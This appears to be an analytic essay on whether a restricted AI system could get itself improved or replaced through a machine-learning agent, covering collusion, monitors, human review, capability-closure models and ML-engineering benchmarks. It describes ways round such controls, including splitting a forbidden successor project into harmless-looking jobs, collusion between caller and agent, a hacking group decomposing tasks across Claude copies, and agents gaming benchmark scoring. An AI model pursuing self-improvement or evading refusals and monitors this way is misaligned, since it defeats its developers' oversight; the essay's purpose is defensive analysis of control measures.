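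Christiano was not persuaded that AI would help "not at all" with control, but he acknowledged that researchers can test improvements in AI by experiment, whereas checking work on control may require consulting a person. An ML agent faces a simple version of this problem. It can measure how well a new model predicts the stability of crystals, but it cannot use any score in the specification to determine whether the caller should have the model.

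### The parity principle and its critics

Philosophers have debated a similar boundary between people and their tools. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed what philosophers now call the parity principle: a process outside someone's head is part of their thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it happened inside. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he opens the notebook, just as Inga does before she recalls it.

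Clark and Chalmers did not count every tool a person uses as part of that person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he almost always has it with him, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts what he once chose to write there. They also allowed that another person might play this role, given enough trust, reliance and availability.

An ML agent is a poor match for the notebook if it takes hours to respond, belongs to another company and sometimes refuses. The stability predictor it builds is a much better match, because the materials-science system can consult it whenever it considers a new crystal and will probably trust the answer, since it lacks the machine learning expertise to question it. The parity principle therefore gives more reason to count the predictor as part of the caller than to count the agent that built it. But an ML agent that responded immediately and never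 refused would be harder to distinguish from one of the caller's own abilities.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that Clark and Chalmers had mistaken something closely connected to the mind for a part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat expands and contracts with the temperature of the room, but that doesn't mean the expansion happens throughout the room. In "The Bounds of Cognition" (2001), they also argued that thinking involves particular kinds of process that notebooks lack. People, for example, tend to remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle.

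The objection that the ML agent is a separate system seems right about expertise, which stays with the agent if the caller receives only results. But the safety concern remains if the caller can use the agent to improve itself, even if the two systems are separate.

The boundary can therefore still help if the developers withheld the knowledge to keep the caller from reasoning about its own training, but it does nothing to prevent self-improvement once the caller can get a better version of itself built.

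### Human engineers who know machine learning

One objection to the tool-access argument is that it implies no AI system working with people who know machine learning has ever been restricted. The materials-science system's engineers know machine learning, so if the system wrote in a report that a stability predictor would help, they might build it one. If access to an ML agent defeats the restriction, access to these engineers should too.

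The objection is partly correct. A restriction on self-improvement always depends on what the people around a system are willing to build for it. If engineers built whatever the system requested without asking why, they would undermine the restriction just as an ML agent could. The terms on which the system can use nearby expertise therefore matter more than the presence of that expertise, which can't defeat a restriction by itself.

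Those terms usually differ greatly between people and software. Engineers may take weeks to build a model, and because their time is limited, they have to decide which requests are worthwhile. Fang and colleagues allowed three hours per dataset. At that rate, one copy of MLZero could work through eight datasets a day, and a company could run many copies. A small team of engineers would notice if the materials-science system began to request fifty models a week, but an automated service might process the requests as ordinary traffic.

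The engineers also know why the company withheld machine learning from the system, so they would see at once that asking for a more capable replacement is different from asking for a stability predictor. An ML agent may receive only a task description and some files. If the agent belongs to another company, its input may not show that the caller is restricted, or even that the caller is an AI system.

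Engineers can refuse a request and take their concerns to a manager. A provider can train an ML agent to refuse too, but the agent's main job is to complete the tasks it receives. A provider can also restrict help with machine learning, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, but those limits depended on the subject of a request, which could be the same in a harmless student project and an attempt to build a successor.

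A company could make its ML agent more like a cautious engineer by giving it a quota, information about the caller and authority to refuse. The difference between the agent and an engineer could also shrink because people do less. Ngo expected strong pressure to remove people for efficiency. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's work carrying it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that removing people was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. If the company's engineers stopped examining requests because the ML agent's models were better than theirs, their knowledge of machine learning would no longer protect anyone.

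### Conditions under which separation improves safety

An ML agent's separateness protects people only if the agent can refuse a request for reasons the caller doesn't control. The company could test this by mixing ordinary requests with ones it would want refused, such as building a successor or retraining the caller's weights. It would count how many forbidden projects the agent started and how many legitimate ones it turned down. It could then repeat the test after letting the caller write the agent's standing instructions. If the agent stopped refusing forbidden requests, its earlier refusals would offer little protection against the caller.

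The agent's refusals are also a weaker safeguard if the two systems can collude. Drexler thought collusion was easiest among a few similar systems that deal with each other repeatedly and can observe each other's actions, and hardest among many systems with different histories, opposing objectives and incomplete knowledge of their circumstances. One caller that regularly uses one ML agent meets several of the conditions that favour collusion, especially if both come from the same base model. A commenter on Barnett's post recommended using a model of a different lineage to check a system's work, and limiting messages between systems to what each task requires. Drexler would add independent critics, any one of which could expose a deception. But his case that collusion is fragile rests on reasoning about incentives, not on experiments. The caller could also get a successor without collusion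 if the agent simply follows instructions.

To refuse usefully, the agent also needs some information about a request's purpose. The company could test the agent with pairs of requests that have the same technical content but different uses, and check whether it treats them differently. A harder test would split the work of building a successor into a dozen ordinary jobs, such as cleaning data, writing a training program and building a model to rank answers, and send each job in a separate session.

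Drexler's precautions against collusion could make the second test harder to pass. Copies that keep no memory between tasks, and receive only the information relevant to each, would have difficulty conspiring, but they also couldn't recognise that twelve harmless requests formed one forbidden project. The company could instead give the complete record of requests to a separate monitor that builds nothing. This would work only if neither the caller nor the agent could edit the record, and if it showed which request led to which model.

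The company should also have a person approve each new model before the caller can use it or the model can replace the caller. This removes the automatic replacement that, in Drexler's account, makes "self modification" a natural description. To test the review, the company could occasionally submit an unsuitable model, such as a general language model packaged as a stability predictor, and record how often the reviewers catch it. Approval within seconds or a long run of approvals without any questions would be a warning sign.

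Some models would be hard to classify under Drexler's plan, which runs basic research quickly under general guidance and reserves closer human involvement for applications. The stability predictor is an application when it screens crystals. If the caller also uses the predictions to decide which model to order next, the predictor becomes part of the process that improves the caller, so the company would need to review it for both uses. The reviewers should also examine what the model can do beyond the test in the specification, because the caller wrote that test.

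## Formal models of what combined systems can do

A company that gives a restricted AI access to an ML agent needs to know what the two can do together, whether or not they are separate systems. *Safety is Non-Compositional*, a March 2026 preprint by Cosimo Spera, proposes a way to calculate this from a list of capabilities and a list of rules for combining them. The calculation is easy, but writing lists that match real systems is much harder, and a mistake in them can make a dangerous combination look safe.

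### Capability closure

In Spera's model, each capability is a point. A rule has one or more inputs and one or more outputs, and it applies only when all its inputs are present. For example, the inputs might be access to a customer's account and permission to send money, and the output the ability to issue a refund. Mathematicians call such a rule a hyperedge because it can connect more than two points, unlike an edge in an ordinary graph.

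The capability closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything that the rules can produce from A. The calculation runs in rounds:

C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ plus the outputs of every rule whose inputs are all in Cᵢ

The computation of the closure ends when a round adds nothing new. If there are n capabilities in total, this takes at most n rounds, since every round before the last adds at least one. The output of one rule can be an input to another, so the closure includes capabilities that a system reaches only after many steps.

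Whoever applies the model also chooses a set of forbidden capabilities, F. A starting set is safe if its closure contains nothing from F.

### Two safe systems that are unsafe together

Spera's main result, Theorem 9.2, is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe even though their union is unsafe. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden one, f, and a single rule that produces f from u₁ and u₂ together. An agent that has only u₁ can't fire the rule, so its closure is just u₁, and the same holds for an agent that has only u₂. If the two agents pool their capabilities, the rule fires and they reach f.

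Two agents can together reach a capability that neither could reach alone only if some rule has more than one input. If every rule had exactly one input, each capability the pair reached could be traced back along a chain to a single starting capability. An agent that started with that capability could have followed the chain alone, so developers could check the agents one at a time and miss nothing. If even one rule needs inputs from both agents, separate checks may not be enough.

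A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), gives an example from a telecommunications company. A billing agent and a payment agent are each safe on their own, but one capability from each is enough to produce a third that the payment-card industry's security standard forbids.

Spera describes his proof as the first formal one of its kind, though software engineers have studied for decades how components that work correctly alone can fail in combination. The proof is very short, which Spera considers a strength because it shows how little a system needs for the problem to arise. But it establishes only that such combinations are possible, and experiments are needed to find out how common they are.

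### The caller and the ML agent as sets of capabilities

Four capabilities are enough to apply the model to a caller and an ML agent:

- s is the ability to state a task, including the data and the measure of success.
- m is skill in building machine learning models.
- c is computing power.
- w is access to the caller's weights or its recorded outputs. (Recorded outputs count because developers can train one model to imitate another from its answers, a technique called distillation.)

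There are two rules. Together, s, m and c give a component model. If w is also present, the four give an improved caller.

Suppose the caller is the materials-science system, which has s and w. The ML agent has m and c. It also has s, because it runs on a general language model that can both state tasks and carry them out.

| Starting set | What the rules add | Closure |
|---|---|---|
| Caller: s, w | Nothing | s, w |
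| ML agent: s, m, c | A component model | s, m, c, component model |
| Both: s, m, c, w | A component model and an improved caller | s, m, c, w, component model, improved caller |
| Both, after the company removes w: s, m, c | A component model | s, m, c, component model |

If the company forbids only an improved caller, Theorem 9.2 applies. The caller lacks m and c and the agent lacks w, so neither can produce an improved caller alone, but together they can. Removing w prevents this but still lets them produce the component model, so the company could in principle let the caller order crack-tracers and stability predictors without letting it get itself retrained.

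If the company also forbids component models, the theorem adds nothing, because the ML agent can already build them. A check of the agent alone would show that it is unsafe even before anyone connects it to the caller. Once connected, the caller can get a component model by delegating the work to the agent. Most of the argument about tool access concerns this kind of delegation and needs no theorem about combinations.

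MLZero needed only a folder of files and a one-sentence description, which almost any user can supply, so waiting for instructions is a poor reason to deny that the agent has s. Denying it would make component models a joint case, in which neither system could build one alone, and the agent would be called safe only because nobody had yet asked it to build one.

Removing w in practice is harder than deleting it from a table. A company can keep the weights on a server that neither system can read, but the caller's requests to the agent are also outputs, and the agent's operator may store them. A few dozen requests would be little use for distillation, but years of detailed reports might be enough to train a rough copy. That copy would repeat the caller's errors, so the agent would also need corrections or new data to produce an improved version. The second rule leaves this out.

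### The cost of checking combinations

A computer can find a closure quickly. It keeps a count of the missing inputs for each rule, lowers the count whenever one of those inputs appears, and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. The running time grows in proportion to n + mk, where n here is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of inputs to any rule. For a company with 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to four inputs each, the computation would take about 21,000 steps, or a fraction of a second.

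In the follow-up paper, Spera shows that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a language for querying databases. Each rule becomes a line such as "if the system has s and m and c, then it has a component model". Companies could use existing database methods to update the closure when they add a tool, without recalculating everything. The equivalence also shows that deciding whether a combination is safe is P-complete. In practice, one computer can do it in reasonable time, but dividing the work among many processors probably won't make it much faster.

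It would also help to know the minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe sets of capabilities that become safe if any one capability is removed. In the example above, s, m, c and w form such a set if an improved caller is the only thing forbidden. A company with a complete list of these sets could check any new group of agents by seeing whether their pooled capabilities included any set on the list.

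Both of Spera's papers state that deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast general method for it. This cannot be right unless P equals NP, an open question in computer science that most researchers expect to be answered no. A computer can check a set of ten capabilities with eleven quick calculations, one for the closure of the whole set and one for the closure of each of the ten sets left after removing one capability. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is difficult because there can be so many. If a forbidden capability needs twenty ingredients and each has two possible sources, there are more than a million.

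In the first preprint, Spera also wrongly claims that the closure has diminishing returns, meaning that a new capability never adds more to a large set than to a smaller one. His own three-point example is a counterexample, because u₂ adds one capability to an empty set but two, itself and f, to a set that already contains u₁. Neither error affects Theorem 9.2, whose proof anyone can check by hand, but both are reasons for caution about the rest of the paper, which is unreviewed.

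### How often capabilities combine

To find out whether joint rules are common in practice, Spera examined 900 records of tasks that require several software tools, drawn from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench. He counted a record as having a joint dependency if some step needed two or more earlier capabilities at once and no chain of single-input rules could have led to that step. He found joint dependencies in 42.6 percent of the records (95 percent confidence interval, 39.4 to 45.8 percent), including 47.4 percent of those from ToolBench and 36.5 percent of those from TaskBench.

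TaskBench comes with diagrams showing which tools depend on which, but for ToolBench a program inferred the dependencies. Two people labelled a tenth of the records by hand and reached substantial agreement (0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling 900 records, so the true rate could lie well outside it if the program systematically counted too many or too few joint dependencies. Spera acknowledges this problem and planned to repeat the study on two more collections, but those results were pending in the preprint.

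In the follow-up paper, he attributes the same 42.6 percent to customer sessions at a telecommunications company with twelve capabilities, which doesn't match the first account. In the original study, a planning program that ignored joint rules also erred in 38.2 percent of the relevant cases, by starting a step before all its inputs were ready. In the later paper, he treats each of these errors as two safe sets becoming unsafe together, but starting a step too early is a scheduling mistake and need not involve anything forbidden.

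Spera wrote these papers alone and works at a company, Minerva CQ. A companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026), applies the framework to customer service and includes revenue projections. This commercial interest has no bearing on a three-point proof, but it matters more for the data, because one team processed all the records and nobody outside it has repeated the work.

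Even an accurate figure would be a poor measure of danger, because most joint dependencies are harmless, like needing both a date and a destination to book a flight. The figure does suggest that a safety check assuming single-input rules would misdescribe a large share of ordinary tool use.

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that safe parts can be unsafe together. The researchers studied agents that revise their own harness as they work, by adding to their memory, rewriting their prompts and skills, or changing their tools, while the underlying language model stays the same. For each pair of revisions to different parts of the harness, they ran four versions of the agent: the original, one with each revision alone, and one with both. They kept a pair only if the first three versions behaved safely and neither revision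 made the agent worse at its task. They then examined how the agent behaved with both revisions.

Across three sets of safety tests, combined pairs of revisions behaved unsafely in 22 of 157 cases, 2 of 11 and 19 of 1,243. Zhang and colleagues also found 18 groups of three revisions that were unsafe together, although each revision and each pair was safe, so testing pairs would have missed them. The rates for pairs range from under 2 percent to 18 percent and depend heavily on which tasks and revisions the researchers combined, so they are not estimates of how often this happens in ordinary use. None of the tests involved building machine learning models, but they show that combining safe revisions can produce unsafe behavior in running systems, even when no attacker is trying to cause it.

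Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A harness with ten memories, ten prompts or skills and ten tools has 1,300 combinations that include at least two of the three kinds, with no more than one item of each kind. One new tool adds another 120. A caller that orders a component model every week adds a tool each time, and each tool might interact with everything already in the harness.

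### Older results on access rights

Computer security researchers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, though it concerned permissions rather than abilities. They described a computer's protections as a table called an access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user or a program, each column for an object, such as a file, and each cell lists what that subject may do to that object. Commands change the table when certain rights are already present. Langweg explains in *Information Security and Security Architecture* that these commands are built from six basic operations, which add or delete a right and create or delete a subject or an object.

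Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a subject could ever acquire a particular right to an object. They proved that the question is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. The table of access rights can grow without limit, and its commands can carry out the steps of any computer program. An algorithm that always worked could therefore determine whether any program would eventually stop, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible. The question may still be answerable for a particular system, and Harrison and colleagues identified restricted cases that an algorithm can always settle.

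If a system cannot create new subjects or objects, an algorithm can always answer the question, though it may take an impractically long time, according to the lecture slides *Decidability* (2014). *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, lecture slides from Purdue University, lists the question as undecidable even for "monotonic" systems, in which nothing can be deleted and rights only accumulate.

Spera's closure also only adds capabilities, but his problem stays easy because the list of capabilities is finite and fixed in advance. An ML agent weakens that assumption because each component model is a new object that may have capabilities nobody thought to list. A company that lets its caller order any number of models is in this respect closer to the 1976 setting than to Spera's.

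But creation does not always make the question unanswerable. In the same year, as O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* recounts, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which an algorithm can settle it in time proportional to the system's size. Their approach became known as the take-grant model. It represents rights as arrows between subjects and objects, and it allows only four kinds of change:

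- A subject with the "take" right over something can copy any right that it holds.
- A subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject itself holds.
- A subject can create a new object and hold rights over it.
- A subject can give up its own rights.

The question remains easy to answer even if subjects can create unlimited objects, because the same few rules govern everything they create. If the materials-science system can read its own weights and has the grant right over the ML agent, it can give the agent permission to read those weights, which supplies the w that the agent lacked. A company could use the take-grant model to find this route, and any indirect route through a third program, before connecting the two systems.

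This kind of analysis suits some of the four capabilities better than others. Access to weights and access to computing power are permissions that the company assigns and its operating systems can enforce, so the company can look them up. Skill in building models is an ability, which the company can measure only by testing the agent. It can likewise learn what the agent's products can do only by testing them.

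In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. One was in a proof about a restricted class of systems, and the other was in the link between two versions of the safety question. They corrected both, and the main result still held. They also questioned whether the original definition of safety was meaningful and proposed alternatives. Since a founding paper in computer security contained such errors, a recent preprint about AI agents needs at least as much checking.

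### Assumptions behind the closure

In the calculation with s, m, c and w, removing w prevents an improved caller, but only under the example's two rules. An ML agent could ignore the caller's weights and records and start from an existing general language model, many of which anyone can download. Modelling this requires a third rule, in which s, m, c and a general model give a successor. If the agent can download the general model itself, it can reach the successor without w or the caller's help. The earlier calculation was correct for its rules, but it gave false reassurance because the list of rules was incomplete, and the mathematics could not have shown that a rule was missing.

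Spera's rules came from records of past tool use and from published diagrams of how tools depend on each other. Neither source is likely to include a combination that nobody has tried. For an ML agent, developers would have to find the rules by giving it tasks and seeing what it could build, then repeat the tests whenever the agent improved.

The model also treats every capability as either present or absent. In the example, c stands for both the few hours of computing that a stability predictor needs and the far larger amount that a frontier successor needs. Developers can fix this by splitting c into several levels. Skill is harder to divide, because an agent may build one kind of model reliably and another only occasionally. Counting an unreliable skill as absent would be a mistake if the caller can keep trying. An agent that succeeds half the time has about a 97 percent chance of succeeding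 at least once in five independent attempts, although the caller must be able to tell which attempt worked. Spera lists rules that fire with some probability as a subject for future research.

Finally, adding something to an unsafe set can never make it safe, because the closure only accumulates capabilities. Spera notes that the model doesn't directly cover revocable capabilities. A monitor or a cautious ML agent therefore cannot appear in the model as a component that makes the whole system safer. The model can represent a refusal only as a deleted rule or input, which assumes that the agent would refuse every time.

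Real refusals depend on what a system knows about a request. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that used Anthropic's Claude for espionage. The group had Claude break the work into harmless-looking pieces and pass them to other copies of Claude. In Spera's model, this should have gained the hackers nothing, because copies of one system have the same capabilities and pooling them leaves the closure unchanged. The hackers gained from the division because no copy had enough information to recognise the whole task. Splitting a successor project into a dozen ordinary jobs would hide its purpose in the same way.

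## Benchmark tests and company reports on what ML agents can build

The closure calculation assumed that the ML agent has m, skill in building machine learning models. Testing this requires giving the agent models to build. Most researchers who have tried this have used old competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a set problem.

### The MLE-bench test

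*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 Kaggle competitions into a test for AI agents. The agent receives a competition's description and data, then writes and runs code for up to 24 hours. It submits predictions for test cases whose answers it hasn't seen. A grading program scores the predictions and awards any bronze, silver or gold medal that the score would have earned against the people in the original competition. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, a bronze requires a place in the top 10 percent, but with fewer than 250 teams the top 40 percent is enough. The usual summary figure is the medal rate, the share of competitions in which the agent wins any medal.

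MLE-bench's rules require the predictions to come from a model that the agent has built, so the agent can't submit its own guesses. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can produce something like a component model. It doesn't test whether anyone else could run the model afterwards, because the grader receives only the predictions.

Chan and colleagues sorted the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting training time. They put 22 at under two hours, 38 at two to ten hours and 15 at more than ten. One attempt at all 75 takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor, so many teams use only the 22 easiest, known as MLE-bench Lite. One of the Lite competitions concerns the properties of transparent conducting materials, so it closely resembles the request for a crystal stability predictor.

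When OpenAI released the test in October 2024, the best agent won medals in 16.9 percent of the 75 competitions. It combined o1-preview, then a new OpenAI model, with AIDE, a harness designed for Kaggle problems. With eight attempts at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1 percent of them. Agents at the time often failed for mundane reasons, such as running commands that used up the machine's memory or stopping within minutes when they had a full day. Chan and colleagues gave one agent a second graphics processor and found no sign in the logs they read that the agent tried to use it.

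### Medal rates in 2026

By January 2026, the agent ML-Master 2.0 was winning medals in 56.4 percent of all 75 competitions, as Zhu, Cai and colleagues report in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026). It ran on the language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with 24 hours and two RTX 4090 graphics cards. Its medal rate was 75.8 percent on the easiest competitions, 50.9 percent on the middle group and 42.2 percent on the hardest. It submitted valid predictions 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 82.8 percent for o1-preview in 2024.

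Before the test, ML-Master 2.0 worked through 407 other Kaggle competitions and wrote down lessons, such as which types of model suit which data. When Zhu and colleagues removed these lessons, its medal rate on Lite fell from 72.7 to 54.5 percent, though they ran each version only once. A good part of the agent's expertise therefore seems to be in these notes rather than in its model's weights.

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, got a high score from a much smaller model, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which initially won medals in 37.9 percent of the Lite competitions. They trained it on records of a larger model, GLM-5.2, solving similar problems. They then let it practise on tasks of its own and rewarded it after each experiment according to whether the result would have earned a medal. After training, the model, called MLExpert, won medals in 72.7 percent of the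 Lite competitions with 12 hours and one H200 graphics processor. GPT-5.6 Sol in the researchers' harness and GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, both scored 77.3 percent, the highest in the comparison. Lite has only 22 competitions, so the gap is one competition.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested agents on 30 competitions, with 5 from Lite, 21 from the middle group and 4 from the hardest. The best agent on the model GLM 5.2 won medals in 62.5 percent.

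| Competitions | Agent and model | Hardware and time for each | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | AIDE with o1-preview (2024) | One A10, 24 hours | 16.9% |
| All 75 | ML-Master 2.0 with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Two RTX 4090s, 24 hours | 56.4% |
| 30, mostly of medium difficulty | Plain coding session with GLM 5.2 | One A100, 24 hours | 62.5% |
| 22 (Lite) | MLExpert in its own harness | One H200, 12 hours | 72.7% |
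| 22 (Lite) | GPT-5.6 Sol in MLExpert's harness | One H200, 12 hours | 77.3% |

Only the first two rows use the same competitions under roughly similar conditions, and they show a large improvement in about fifteen months. The Lite scores are higher mainly because the competitions are easier. ML-Master 2.0 scored much lower on the full set than on the Lite competitions, where its 75.8 percent was slightly above MLExpert's score.

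The ML-Master 2.0 and MLExpert results are self-reported and come from a public test. The test also has faults. Brilliantov and colleagues corrected four competitions in their set. Three gave the agent files containing the answers, or data from which it could work them out, and the fourth left out information the agent needed. The maintainers of MLE-bench knew about the problems but had put off repairs to keep older scores comparable. Four competitions can change a full-set medal rate by at most about five percentage points, far less than the rise since 2024.

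Memorisation is harder to rule out, because Kaggle's winning solutions are public and a model may have read them in training. Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to disguise their source, and GPT-4o scored about the same (8.4 percent, compared with 8.5 percent on the originals). They warned that this result might not hold for later models.

### Whether the skill lies in the model or the harness

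If ML agents owed their skill to elaborate harnesses, a company could keep that skill from a restricted system by not connecting the system to one. In 2024, the harness mattered a great deal. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7 percent of competitions with AIDE but in only 4.4 and 0.8 percent with two general-purpose harnesses. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that one model can perform very differently in different harnesses.

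Brilliantov and colleagues tested this by holding the model, hardware and time limit fixed. Their simplest agent was a single session in which the model could read and write files, run commands, check the remaining time and register its results. Whenever it stopped early, it received a short message to continue. They compared this agent with four published harnesses that add search procedures, memory systems or teams of cooperating agents. With GLM 5.2, the plain session won medals in 62.5 percent of competitions, while the best harness won them in 47.1 percent. With other strong models, the plain session was ahead or statistically tied.

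The largest gain came from letting the model run commands itself, instead of only writing a program as text for other software to run. Most additions beyond that made little difference, and some may have done harm. On a subset of 14 competitions, the plain session's medal rate was 55.7 percent, compared with 33.3 percent when three copies worked in parallel and could message each other. One of the elaborate harnesses did better on average only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and even there the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Elaborate harnesses seem to make up for weaknesses that stronger models no longer have.

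The limits on a restricted system therefore have to cover more than products sold as ML agents. A company might connect its restricted materials-science system to a general coding assistant for help with data analysis. If the assistant runs on a strong model and can execute code on a machine with a graphics processor, it is already an ML agent in practice.

### Tasks from published science

Unlike a scientist's request, a Kaggle competition may pose a problem that thousands of people have already worked on and discussed in public. *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 90 research papers published in Nature-family journals between 2022 and 2025. The tasks cover six areas, including protein biology, molecular design and physical modelling. In each task, the agent tries to match the performance of the paper's method without seeing the paper.

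The agent receives a description of the task, an account of the data and the data themselves. It has four hours and, for nearly all tasks, one graphics processor. It can't search the web. Wang and colleagues measure its success by a relative gap, g:

g = (agent's score − published score) ÷ size of the published score

They reverse the sign if a lower score is better. Suppose a published model predicts the temperature at which crystals break down with an average error of 20 degrees. If an agent's model has an average error of 19 degrees, g is 0.05 and the agent matches the paper, since g is at least zero. If the average error is 17 degrees, g is 0.15 and the agent surpasses the paper, since g is above 0.1.

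The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, matched or beat the published result on 47.8 percent of tasks and surpassed it by the required margin on 17.8 percent. It matched 6 of 13 papers in physical modelling and 5 of 11 in molecular design, but only 3 of 14 in biomedical modelling. Wang and colleagues published these results in June 2026, so newer models may do better.

These rates understate how useful the agent would be to a caller. Claude Opus 4.7's median gap was −0.007, so on a typical task its model was less than one percent worse than the published one. The materials-science system only needs a predictor good enough to screen crystals, and a model slightly worse than one in a leading journal would often do.

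Wang and colleagues also examined how agents succeeded and failed, using 900 runs by ten of the models. Agents most often succeeded by turning a scientific problem into an ordinary prediction problem and applying standard methods, which accounted for 45.5 percent of valid successes. Choosing the wrong method caused 45.1 percent of failures, and too little computation caused 24.4 percent. Misunderstanding the task was not a major cause. The agents' expertise is thus broad and conventional, which limits them as scientists but matters less to a caller that wants a conventional model.

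*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025) argues that MLE-bench's emphasis on handling data, running experiments and formatting submissions may draw attention away from a core understanding of machine learning. This is a good reason to doubt that a medal shows research ability. But it does little to weaken the argument about tool access, which requires an agent that returns working models, because handling data and running experiments are much of that job.

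Other researchers have used parts of NatureBench, and their results again depend heavily on which tasks were selected. Du and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 matched all ten papers on a ten-task Lite version, whereas it matched 44.4 percent of the full 90. Kimi K3, an open model, surpassed seven of the ten. When Brilliantov and colleagues gave Kimi K3 eight hours on each of 40 tasks, it surpassed the paper on 26.7 percent of them with the plain session.

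### What the tests provide and a caller would have to supply

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their competitions come with clear problem statements, clean and well-documented data and a definite measure of success. They write that in real AI research, finding the data and the measure is part of the problem. A caller would have to supply these itself or get the agent to work them out. The tests also provide data already split into training and test sets, the step at which the crystal predictor could go wrong.

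NatureBench agents also had the advantage that they could submit predictions during their work and learn how these scored on the hidden test cases. The materials-science system couldn't offer this for crystals that nobody has measured. MLE-bench is more realistic in this respect because its checking service tells the agent only whether a file has the right format, so the agent has to judge its own attempts on data it has set aside. In the 14-competition test by Brilliantov and colleagues, the plain session's medal rate was 55.7 percent when it chose which attempt to submit, and would have been 60.4 percent if it had always chosen the best one. So agents can judge their own models fairly well, at least when the test cases resemble the training data. MLE-bench was designed to ensure that resemblance, but a caller that plans to use its predictor on an unfamiliar family of crystals can't count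 on it.

Building NatureBench showed how hard it can be to write a good specification. Wang and colleagues started with about 5,500 journal items, of which about 2,500 were research articles. Only some 200 of these had a suitable machine learning task, complete public data and a score that a program could compute. AI agents then prepared the tasks, and people confirmed the critical corrections. About 160 tasks passed many checks, including trial runs. But when agents tried to solve them, further faults appeared, such as answers hidden in the data, distorted task definitions and scores that couldn't distinguish a shortcut from a real solution. Wang and colleagues repaired some tasks and dropped the rest, leaving 90. More than two-fifths of the specifications that had passed every earlier check were therefore dropped, even though each had a finished paper to draw on.

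Du and colleagues had less trouble using AI agents to turn old Kaggle competitions into training tasks. Human reviewers rejected only 6 of 160 tasks in the final review. The work was probably easier because Kaggle's organisers had already done the difficult part, which was deciding what to predict and how to score it.

This evidence weakens the premise that writing a specification takes far less expertise than doing the work. But the caller doesn't need that expertise itself. AI agents wrote most of the NatureBench specifications, so an ML agent could draft one from the caller's data and ask the caller about the chemistry. The materials-science system would then only need to answer questions about its own subject correctly.

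A bad specification also lets the agent cheat. After each NatureBench run, another language model checked for shortcuts, such as made-up outputs or predictions tuned to the scoring service. It rejected 13 submissions from GPT-5.5 and none from the two Claude Opus models. Without this check, some of those submissions would have counted as successes. A caller with no knowledge of machine learning would have trouble telling them from real successes and might use a worthless predictor until laboratory results contradicted it.

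### From set tasks to self-improvement

The tests give good evidence that a caller could gain component models, the mildest of the four senses of self-improvement. The evidence for the other three is weaker.

Du and colleagues used MLExpert to redesign the harness, or surrounding software, of a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, so that it would answer more questions from a mathematics competition for American school students. On questions from years that the redesign hadn't used, the model's score rose from 20.0 percent with the original harness to 43.7 percent with the new one, with no change to its weights. The new harness called the model about eight times per question instead of once. The extra calls explain only part of the gain, because asking the model five times and taking the most common answer raised the score to just 24.8 percent. An ML agent with permission to edit the materials-science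 system's harness might find similar gains if it had a set of questions with known answers to work from.

Developing MLExpert took more than established training methods. Training on GLM-5.2's records and other examples raised the model's Lite medal rate from 37.9 to 62.1 percent. Du and colleagues then tried two established forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, but these lowered the rate to 56.1 and 60.6 percent. Only a new method, which rewards the decisions leading up to each experiment separately, raised it to 72.7 percent. An ML agent that applied well-known recipes could have managed the first improvement, but the second required people to recognise why the standard methods failed and invent another. Medals don't measure this kind of work, although this is only one project and a current agent might well think of such a method.

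Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of work more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote those papers assessed the agents' results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

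Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they contrast sharply with the medal rates. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks. Agents now solve a large fraction of it, but in these two cases they could carry out the experiments and did not produce research that the experts accepted.

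This reduces the worry about a successor but doesn't remove it. An ML agent doesn't need to make a publishable discovery to meet a caller's request for a system with fewer errors. It could train an open general model on the caller's corrected records, which is engineering that the agents in the study could do. A successor more capable than any existing system would probably also need new research and far more computing power than any of these tests allowed.

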